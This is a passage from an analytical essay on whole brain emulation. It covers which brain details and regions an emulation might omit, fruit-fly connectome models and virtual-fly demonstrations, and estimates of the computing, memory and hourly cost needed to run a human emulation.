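Byrnes suggested in 2023 that emulations could fill the economic role of purpose-built AI, which would make a ban on AI development easier to keep. But Benson-Tilsen's objection is also strongest under a ban. He expects a long pause to be hard to maintain because people can discover new algorithms with little computing power, and he sees emulation research as one way to discover them. Governments that banned AI development but paid for brain emulation might therefore be funding the research most likely to undermine the ban.

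## Which parts and processes of a brain an emulation can leave out

Emulations would be cheaper to run, and might arrive sooner, if engineers could leave out much of the brain. Leaving out physical detail would probably save the most. A neuron contains billions of molecules, but the simplest models describe its state with one or two numbers. Engineers might also leave out slow processes, such as those that form lasting memories, or whole regions, such as the cerebellum.

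### Why most molecules might not matter

The usual argument for leaving out detail, which Dalrymple sets out in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, starts from how fast people think. A driver who sees a brake light moves her foot within about a second. Her reaction passes through many neurons in turn, so each one has to respond much faster than that. Chemicals drift through tissue too slowly to carry the signal any distance, so it must travel as electricity except at synapses, where chemicals cross a tiny gap. In tissue, voltage differences exist only across membranes. Dalrymple concludes that the information processing behind thought depends on what happens in membranes and synapses. If so, an emulation could ignore most of what goes on inside a cell, including its genes.

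Diffusion is slow except over tiny distances. A molecule takes roughly t = x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D measures how quickly it spreads, so ten times the distance takes a hundred times as long. For a small molecule in brain tissue, D is about 0.5 square micrometres per millisecond. The molecule can therefore cross a synapse in less than a millionth of a second, but it needs about ten seconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre.

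Dalrymple's plan records membrane proteins as well as wiring, because a wiring diagram alone would not be enough. He expects dozens of kinds of these proteins to differ enough to matter. He also sees about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main class of cells, would be an obstacle to his plan. Glia affect how fast nerve fibres conduct signals, and may do a sizeable amount of slow computation.

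Hanson argues on different grounds that an emulation needs only a small fraction of the brain's physical properties. The brain takes in signals from the senses, combines them with its stored state and sends signals to the muscles. To do this reliably, it has to protect its signals from whatever else is going on inside it, such as changes in temperature and the repair of worn-out parts, so most of its physical properties can't affect the output. Cochlear implants are an encouraging example, since they let many deaf people follow speech without reproducing the fluid and membranes of the inner ear.

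This argument works best for devices that people design. An engineer can keep a radio's power supply from disturbing its signal because she knows which parts carry the signal. Natural selection involves no such planning, so if a by-product of a cell's chemistry happened to improve an animal's responses, it could become part of the signal. The brain probably does contain a great deal of irrelevant physics, but engineers can't identify it from either argument.

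### Circuits that are hard to copy blindly

Byrnes doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without first working out what its circuits do. His examples include a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. While a mother nurses, these neurons fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. Researchers spent decades working out how the cells do this, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain and the cells were unusually easy to reach. In a model from 2008, apparently the first to reproduce the pulses, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Some of these chemicals spread through surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses. But an engineer who knew what the circuit was for could replace all of this mechanism with a rule that releases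 a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

Other circuits depend on events that happened hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. This timing seems to involve two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex. They begin 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds might find its responses baffling. Byrnes suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to recall three hours after thinking about it than the next day, an ability that an emulated scientist would need.

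An emulation may still not need to track individual molecules. Two slowly changing numbers per neuron might be enough to reproduce the taste effect, but it is hard to find out which two to include. Many of the brain's receptors start chains of chemical reactions rather than changing a neuron's voltage directly. These reactions may alter how its synapses change during learning, which genes it uses or what it releases, over almost any length of time.

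The work would be easier if brains had only a few kinds of neuron, each repeated many times. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types, which software could recognise by their shape. But the recent map of a male fruit fly's nervous system lists 11,691 types, or about 14 neurons per type, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Cells of different types may still follow the same equations, so modellers might need far fewer equations than types.

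Byrnes wishes he were wrong, because if a program imitated a kind, clever adult but broke whenever anyone altered it, people could run many copies without fearing that someone would redesign them. But engineers who understood the circuits well enough to simplify them could also give an emulation ten times as much cortex, or replace its drives with a wish to raise a company's share price.

### Mandelbaum's objection

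In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that copying a person's connectome would copy her mind, because serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons behave without changing how they connect. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and synapse and can switch an entire circuit on or off. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering her wiring. Hormones made elsewhere in the body, such as testosterone, also affect behaviour.

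Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The mind may depend on functions below the level of whole neurons. Engineers would then have to collect far more data, and in the worst case copy the brain molecule by molecule, which would make emulation much less appealing. Or consciousness may depend on the biological material itself, in which case no computer program could be conscious.

One argument for this biological theory comes from experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name three or four letters from any row the experimenter picks afterwards, but only three or four in total if she asks for all twelve. The philosopher Ned Block infers that they consciously saw letters they couldn't report, and concludes that being conscious of something must be more than having it available for use. Other researchers dispute this. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody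 has ruled out the biological theory.

He then argues that uploads without consciousness might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a mind that felt nothing might have no desires. It might have no beliefs either, because some theories define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to cause action. A billion such uploads could perform calculations, but nobody would know how to direct them.

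Mandelbaum's chemical evidence is a good reason to think that a wiring diagram is not enough. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose workshop participants mostly allowed for some chemical detail. A model can represent dopamine by its concentration in each small volume of tissue, without tracking every molecule. The argument about motivation also has a gap, because an emulation that reproduces everything that causes the accountant to open the next tax return will open it too, whether or not it feels anything. The objection is much more serious for an emulation whose builders left out the dopamine.

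### Learning, and emulations that cannot learn

Dalrymple's argument from reaction times applies only to what a brain does quickly. Learning can change synapses within seconds or minutes, but making the change last takes hours and requires new proteins, which cells build from instructions in their genes. When experimenters block protein production around the time of training, animals usually remember what they learned for about an hour and then forget it. The driver would therefore need her genes to remember the near miss next week, even if she can brake without them.

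Byrnes accepts the conventional view that people learn mainly through changes in and around synapses. He thinks neurons also store some information in the cell nucleus, by changing which genes they use, and that an emulation that left out this information might not behave like the original.

An emulation could learn without simulating any genes. Its designers could write an update rule that strengthens a synapse whenever the cell's chemistry would have done so. But they would first have to discover that rule, which may differ between brain regions and cell types. They can't work it out from a wiring map alone. A study led by Columbia University combined a wiring map with other data to model the circuit that an elephantnose fish uses to predict its own sensory signals. Google Research calls the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, though it covers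 only part of the fish's hindbrain.

A frozen emulation would probably keep some short-term memory, because brains hold information for a few seconds partly through continuing activity. A frozen accountant might complete a simple tax return using what the original knew on the day of the scan. But it would have to keep notes about its clients and reread them, and it would never become fluent in a new tax code. Hanson's spurs, which last only a working day, would still need at least a day's memory.

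Real neurons also adjust their own sensitivity after hours of too much or too little activity, which helps keep the brain stable. A frozen emulation would lose this correction, so small errors in its parameters might let activity die away, or spread as it does in a seizure. Engineers could add an artificial control to prevent this, but every such addition makes the program less of a copy.

### What the worm and fly models leave out

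Animal models give the most direct evidence about how much detail matters. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, no program reproduces all of the worm's behaviour from that wiring. In the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, one participant attributes this partly to low investment and the small number of people working on it. Another cause is chemical signalling outside synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) note in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* that, because of such signalling, the worm's wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through its nervous system.

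Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. Their model contains about 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across a neuron's membrane, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input the neuron has recently received. Without new input, g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds and v returns to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. For each neuron it connects to, its pulse raises g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. By these equations, a resting neuron fires when about 160 excitatory synapses become active at once.

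The 0.275 was the only number the researchers could adjust. Everything else came from the wiring map, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier studies. They left out hormones, learning, the shapes of the neurons and the differences between receptors.

The model still reproduced the first step in feeding. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. They also tested the model against living flies, using light to switch on one type of neuron at a time. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four types the model had not predicted.

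The model was right about 95% of the 106 types, but always guessing "no" would have been right about 87%, because so few types had any effect. Its positive predictions are better evidence, since ten out of 11 were right. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons biologists had thought triggered attraction would discourage feeding, but wouldn't stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Of the 164 predictions tested, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the 106 types.

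Some of the model's errors support Byrnes and Mandelbaum. The model wrongly predicted that flies could start feeding without a type of neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. Suppressing a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea. The model also failed on some inhibitory neurons. All its neurons are silent until something activates them, so it has no background activity to inhibit.

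The results show that modellers can leave out a great deal of detail when reproducing a brief response that depends mainly on ordinary synapses. They are much weaker evidence about what an emulation of a human accountant could leave out. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring drives much of the flies' behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

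### What moved the virtual flies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much weaker claims.

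The decisions to eat and groom came largely from the wiring. Virtual sugar activated the taste neurons in Shiu's model, which activated the motor neuron for feeding. Virtual dust activated touch neurons on the antennae, which led to activity in neurons that trigger grooming.

Eon's simulated fly moved its legs using existing software controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model only steered the fly and set its speed, through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body. The team set by hand how strongly those neurons affected the controllers. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The simulation also included a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls that model's activity "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

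Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed how misleading a realistic walk can be. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body, which they called a digital sphinx. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The sphinx walked much like a real fly. Only the added network learned, so a randomly connected brain would probably have worked as well. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls it a "reduction-to-triviality exercise" aimed at Eon's claims. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, using a network trained on the behaviour of real flies.

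In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that any random network might also make Eon's fly walk, and that the company hadn't published enough for anyone to tell. Shiu agreed that the fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin. The article says Eon used reinforcement learning, while Eon describes imitation learning, but in both accounts the walking came from training outside the brain model. The digital sphinx doesn't undermine the 2024 feeding results, because the model behind them had no trained network attached and stopped working when the researchers shuffled its connections. Eon could run the same shuffling test on its virtual fly.

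A newer wiring map might let modellers replace some of the added parts. The male fly connectome, published in *Cell* in September 2026, includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals to and from the body. The cord may be important to include. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map of a fly's nervous system, published in June. That map suggests that many local circuits control behaviour together, with less direction from the brain than scientists had assumed.

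Within days of the September paper, programmers had connected the new map to video games. In one project, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates 3,335 model neurons that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour, and the program converts the resulting activity into turning, moving and firing. When the character takes damage, the project's update rule stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Infobae reports that the character still could not survive after thousands of rounds. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, the developer warns that there is no evidence of learning and that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. In a similar project using Mario, the character repeatedly jumps into a wall.

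A more impressive video shows a simulated fly playing Beat Saber, a game of hitting targets in time to music. Mineault reports that the fly's developer trained it heavily on a single track, that it can't play others and that it makes little use of what it sees. Other developers train a flexible network on top of the wiring or train the connections themselves, and Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in those cases. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't show that the wiring can turn sensation into movement without such training.

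### Leaving out whole regions

If an emulation could do without an entire region, engineers wouldn't have to work out how much detail its cells need. The cerebellum is an obvious candidate because it contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons and a few people have lived without one. In 2015, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with dizziness and nausea whose scans showed that she had no cerebellum. She didn't walk until she was seven, and her speech was hard to understand until she was six. As an adult she was unsteady and slurred her words slightly, but her movement problems were only mild to moderate.

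Deleting the cerebellum might save little computing. Suppose each step of a simulation takes a units of computing per neuron and b per synapse, so that N neurons and S synapses take aN + bS. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each. Most of its synapses are on roughly 15 million much larger Purkinje cells. If each Purkinje cell receives 200,000 synapses, they receive three trillion in total. With its other cells included, the cerebellum might have five trillion synapses, out of perhaps 200 trillion in the whole brain.

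Leaving out the cerebellum saves 2.5% of an emulation's compute if all of that compute goes to updating synapses. The saving rises to about 6% if updating a neuron takes as much compute as updating 100 synapses, and to about 26% if it takes as much as updating 1,000. It approaches 80% only if updating synapses takes almost no compute. The cerebellum's synapse count is a rough estimate, but even if it were four times as high, the 2.5% figure would rise only to about 9%.

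Removing half of the cerebral cortex would save far more, because the cortex has most of the brain's synapses. By the count of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, one hemisphere has about 40% of the brain's total. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, though they usually have one weak hand and can't see to one side. In 2019, researchers scanned six adults who had this surgery as children and found the usual brain networks in the remaining hemisphere, with unusually strong connections between them. A girl born without a right hemisphere could see on both sides, because her left hemisphere processed both.

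People who function well without large parts of the brain had years to adapt while their brains were still developing. Engineers who deleted half the cortex from an emulated adult would be altering a brain that had already developed. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually lose most of their speech, and damage to an adult's cerebellum can impair planning and emotion as well as movement. The best-known cases may also be misleading, because doctors are especially likely to write up patients who do surprisingly well.

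Byrnes estimates that engineers who understood the brain's algorithms might save less than a factor of ten by dropping the sense of smell, adjusting motivations and making other design changes. Even a factor of two could be decisive in a competitive market, but these savings would be small compared with what engineers gain by not simulating molecules.

An emulation that lost a region might relearn what it could no longer do, but a frozen one couldn't, so the more of the brain engineers remove, the more they may need its update rules. At the typical speed in Hanson's book, an emulation could get seven years of practice in less than three days, and every later copy would inherit the result. But an adult brain may not be able to reorganise itself as a child's does. Engineers might first have to make its connections more changeable, which could also alter the memories and character stored in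 them.

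## How much computing an emulation would need

Even if engineers could ignore individual molecules, an emulation would have to track trillions of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing required ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail matters. If the highest estimate is right, all the computers on Earth together couldn't run one emulation, but at the lowest, an emulated accountant could cost less per hour than a human one.

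### How to build an estimate

A computer simulates a brain in small steps of time and updates every synapse and neuron at each step. The work per second is therefore

synapses × updates per second × operations per update,

plus a similar product for the neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues work through a moderately detailed case. They divide each neuron into five compartments and calculate how electric current flows through each one's membrane. Each synapse has a store of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 a second, and updating a synapse takes about eight operations. For 170 trillion synapses, this gives

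(1.7 × 10¹⁴) × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The 86 billion neurons need about 3.45 million operations a second each, which adds only 2%.

An estimate that leaves out the synapses will therefore be far too low. A caption in the 2025 report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse brain, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the report's online summary, gives a figure 50 to 100 times as high. The caption seems to count only neurons, because its rate of 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second per neuron gives a total of 0.2 × 10¹⁴ to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for 70 million neurons.

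The human figure could also be too low. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the published range, the total is about six times higher. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a fully realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. A hundred times as many compartments would roughly triple the total if each compartment needs the same amount of computing. Their estimate also leaves out glia, chemicals such as dopamine, and long-term learning, so the emulation it describes could not learn anything lasting.

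### Copying a brain and matching its performance

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain at several levels of detail. The least demanding emulation tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons. More demanding ones track each neuron's firing, the voltages in its many compartments, or the concentrations of chemicals inside it.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, by any method, not just emulation. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four kinds of evidence. In one calculation, he assumed that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second and that each requires 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another used the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of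 information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, which suggests an upper limit on the computing needed.

He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, his central figure, would more likely than not be enough with the right software, which might be very hard to create. That software wouldn't have to contain anyone's memories or work the way a brain does.

The table converts each estimate into a number of H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI, at 67 trillion operations a second each. The conversion covers only arithmetic, not memory.

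| Estimate | What the program has to do | FLOP/s | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Copy five-compartment neurons and their synapses, without long-term learning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the voltages in many compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 150 million |
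| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the states and locations of groups of proteins | 10³⁰ | 15 million billion |
| Carlsmith | Do the brain's tasks equally well by any method | 10¹⁵ | 15 |

The figure of 10¹⁵ appears twice, but the two programs would be very different. A copy that tracked only the average activity of large groups of neurons would probably lose most of what the person had learned, since much of that seems to be stored in individual synapses. Carlsmith's program might do a job such as accounting very well without reproducing any particular person's mind.

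Most participants in the 2007 workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail that corresponds to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s in the table. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, and the 2025 case is near the bottom.

### What an hour would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the 2025 case with Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips. Colossus could provide about half the computing that the emulation needs. Its theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough, but an H100 reaches its share of that peak only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, as it does when running a language model. The brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for this, so an emulation would have to use the chip's ordinary circuits, which give 100,000 H100s a total of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

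Engineers could save most of this work by updating synapses only when a signal arrives, a method called event-driven simulation. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so nearly all of a synapse's 10,000 updates each second just calculate how its state fades. A formula can give the same result in one step when the next signal arrives. If that takes 100 operations and signals arrive once a second, each synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons would still need regular updates, which would then account for most of the work, so the total would fall only about 44-fold.

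The 2026 memo that estimated scanning costs uses this method to reduce the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s. It assumes a saving of about 25-fold, after accounting for the computing needed to keep track of the signals, and adds an allowance for learning. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. A skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one human hour of work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the human worker.

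At Carlsmith's central estimate, 15 H100 chips would be enough, at a total of $30 an hour. If the program consisted entirely of dense matrix multiplication, a single H100 might be enough, at $2 an hour. How the cost of emulated workers compares with that of human workers therefore depends on whether someone can replace the copied mechanism with a program that does the same work but needs far less computing.

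Emulations would also have to compete with AI models for chips. The 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which would be enough for only 2,000 emulations. The economy Hanson describes, run mostly by ems, would need far cheaper computing.

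How soon computing could become cheap enough depends on which part of the computer limits the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024. Processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. If the cost of an emulation fell as fast as processing speed grew, it would drop from $40,000 to $200 an hour in about ten years. If it fell as fast as memory grew, the same drop would take about 17 years. These estimates are rough because the two machines didn't cost the same.

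### Why memory may matter more than arithmetic

A simulation has to keep the current state of every synapse in memory that its processors can reach quickly. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes, which is within the one to three petabytes given in the online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo doubles the storage per synapse so that the emulation can learn, bringing the total to about five petabytes.

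These figures don't fit the memo's count of 20,000 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding three to five petabytes takes 37,500 to 62,500 chips. One of the memo's appendices, most of which were written by a language model, explains the difference. Storing numbers less precisely reduces the total to 3.5 petabytes, or about 44,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses then reduces it to two petabytes in the central case and one in the optimistic case. Two petabytes would fill 25,000 chips, which the memo rounds down to 20,000.

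The $40,000 an hour would pay for an emulation with more than two fifths of its synapses deleted. According to the memo, nobody has tested such deletion in a realistic brain simulation. A weak synapse may well be unimportant on its own, but a neuron with thousands of weak inputs may depend on their combined effect. Keeping every synapse would cost nearly $90,000 an hour, or about $112,000 if the numbers used in learning had to stay fully precise.

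The inputs taken from the 2025 report are more reliable. The operations per synapse and the number of synapses do multiply to 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The later adjustments are more doubtful. The memo estimates that about 5,000 chips could handle the arithmetic after all the savings, but it appears to count the benefit of less precise numbers twice, and the correct figure is about 9,000. This mistake doesn't affect the price, because the memory requires more than 9,000 chips.

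Moving the data could be harder than storing it. A simulation that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would have to read 27 exabytes a second. An H100 chip can read only about three terabytes a second from its memory, so the emulation would need about nine million of them just to read its synapses in time. Event-driven simulation avoids this, because it reads a synapse only when a signal arrives. But few programs for modelling brains on graphics chips support it, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once.

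Computers' speed at arithmetic has been growing faster than their speed at moving data. Over the past two decades, peak processor speed has roughly tripled every two years, while in each two-year period the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and that of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. If these trends continue, emulations designed for future machines might have to use even less memory for each calculation.

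### How fast an emulation could run

Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a person, but early emulations would probably run much closer to human speed. In the simplest design, every chip has to finish its part of a 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time and exchange signals with the others before any of them can start the next step. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds to do both.

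With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes roughly 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times human speed, they have ten microseconds per step, so they can't finish the updates in time. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

The arithmetic for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would take more than two million chips. Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but wouldn't shorten the distance signals have to travel. At that speed, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels about 20 metres along an optical fibre. A nerve signal often takes about a millisecond to affect the next neuron, so chips could exchange signals every ten steps instead of after each one. That would still leave only one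 microsecond for each exchange, about as long as a single round trip on a fast network.

A lower speed would slow competition among emulations. In the earlier example, pared-down accountants took two and a half weeks to make up half the population. At five times human speed, they would need nearly ten years. A supervisor who checked an emulation once a day would miss five days of its experience instead of nearly three years. These figures are for current hardware, so they may not hold in the 2040s, when Schons hopes to see human emulations.

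### The largest simulations so far

Nobody has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain at human speed. Japanese researchers used the K supercomputer to simulate a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output cells changed their firing rates within the range measured in animals.

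*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan University model, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. On 14,012 graphics processors, simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. The memo's figure of about 1/120 of real time therefore describes the busiest run. Recordings from human brains often show average rates of only 0.5 to 4 firings a second, so the 65-second result is more relevant.

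Quieter neurons might not make the model much faster, though. Between the slowest and fastest firing rates, activity rose more than fourfold, but computing time less than doubled. If that trend held down to a brain in which no neurons fired, the model would still run more than 45 times slower than real time. Much of the computing time was evidently spent on work that didn't depend on the number of signals.

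The model was also much simpler than an emulation would be. Its neurons had an average of 1,000 inputs each, or 100 in the cerebellum. Lu and colleagues note that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000, and they attribute the model's low number to limits on memory access and communication. They also left out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons.

To test the model, one of the researchers lay in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant a series of pictures were. The team worked out the input to the visual area from the scan, fed it into the model and used the resulting activity to predict the ratings. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is modest evidence that the model's large-scale wiring transmits signals realistically. It's very little evidence that the model evaluates pictures as the researcher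 does, because the team used the researcher's real brain activity and ratings to learn how to interpret the model's response.

*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a companion paper, states that no existing technology could run a nearly complete human brain model with realistic structure faster than real time. Simulations of smaller brains have become more detailed. In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers reported simulating the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer. Their model had about nine million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 6,500 times as many synapses.

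### Training a cheaper copy

The 2025 case needs 14,000 times as much computing as Carlsmith's central figure. Distillation might close part of this gap. Engineers would run the full emulation, record what it did in many situations, and train a smaller network to do the same. AI companies already use this method to make versions of large language models that need less computing.

The training would go faster if the smaller network could learn from the emulation's internal activity. Engineers could train one network to imitate the visual cortex and another the cerebellum, using millions of recorded signals per second from each region. This would work only if the brain divides into regions that engineers can replace separately. Otherwise, they might have to rely on what the emulation says and does, and speech conveys only a few dozen bits of information per second.

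Brief responses would be much easier to copy than long-term behaviour. At $40,000 an hour and human speed, a thousand ten-second examples would cost about $110,000, and engineers could start them all from the same saved state and run them in any order. One example of how someone's beliefs and habits change over a year would cost about $350 million. Running the emulation five times faster would reduce this to $70 million, but the example would still take more than ten weeks. Splitting it among several emulations wouldn't help, because each day depends on the one before.

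One example wouldn't be enough, either. Suppose the emulated accountant argues with a client in March and leaves the profession in October. In another run from the same starting point, a slightly different remark might prevent the argument. To learn how she typically develops, the smaller network would need examples of many possible years. Collecting them could mean putting the accountant through years of experience just to produce training data. Small errors would also build up. If the network remembered each conversation slightly wrongly, it would begin the next with wrong beliefs, and after a year it might have become a different person, even though each day's answers seemed right.

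A firm that only wanted tax returns prepared might not care about any of this. Hanson's spurs would need to behave realistically for only a day, so they would be much easier to distil than an em with a career. But a distilled spur would be a learned imitation with unusually good training data, not an emulation, and it would have to compete with AI trained directly on tax returns.

### Whether digital computers are the wrong material

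The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that better engineering will make digital copies of brains practical. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she accepts that a computer might be able to run a model of the brain in principle, but asks whether anyone could do it with available resources. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if some formal description accounts for everything it can do and people could feasibly run that description on a fundamentally different material.

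She argues that digital computing is wasteful. Someone who signals by holding an arm either up or down sends one bit at a time. If the angle of the arm also carries meaning, the same arm can send much more. But this code depends on what arms can do, so it would be hard to transfer to a lamp that can only be on or off. A digital computer is like the up-or-down code. It ignores most physical properties of its parts, and uses more energy on fans and other controls to keep those properties from disturbing the ones and zeros. This makes it more reliable and lets people run the same program on many different machines.

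Evolving brains did not need that flexibility, and energy was scarce. Chirimuuta therefore expects brains to process information using as many properties of living cells as they can, including chemical reactions that cells first needed for other purposes. A digital copy would have to calculate each of these effects. She concludes that digital hardware cannot feasibly run human-like general AI, by which she means AI that has the full set of human abilities because it approximates the brain's methods.

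The energy figures support her on efficiency. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 would draw 14 megawatts, about 800,000 times the 17 watts she cites for the brain. But this inefficiency doesn't make emulation infeasible. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1,400 an hour, a small part of the $40,000. People already run data centres much larger than this.

To prove emulation infeasible, she would need to show that the copy must include chemistry in great detail. She says one could still estimate how much computing this would take, and the 2008 figures give a rough answer. Tracking chemical concentrations would need about 150 billion H100s, nearly 4,000 times the forecast world supply for 2026. If that much detail is necessary, she is right that emulation will be infeasible on digital computers for a long time. If a few slowly changing numbers per neuron are enough,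 the computing needed stays much closer to the 2025 estimate.

Her evolutionary argument doesn't determine which of these is true. Evolution favoured brains that use little energy, but it also favoured reliable ones, which is why Hanson thinks most of a brain's physical properties don't affect its output. Even if brains use chemistry wherever it saves energy, a simpler calculation might capture its effect. Her argument also doesn't rule out purpose-built AI, since she accepts that digital systems may develop an "alien" kind of intelligence. If she is right, emulations would face more difficulty than purpose-built AI.

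Neuromorphic chips could avoid some of the waste by borrowing features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and doing work only when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, a system built from such chips, can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to hold as many neurons as a human brain, and more than 1,300 to hold as many synapses. At Intel's stated maximum of 2,600 watts each, the systems needed for the synapses would use about 3.5 megawatts, a quarter as much as the H100s. But the detailed neurons in the 2025 case change continuously, which makes them difficult to run on chips that work only when a signal arrives.

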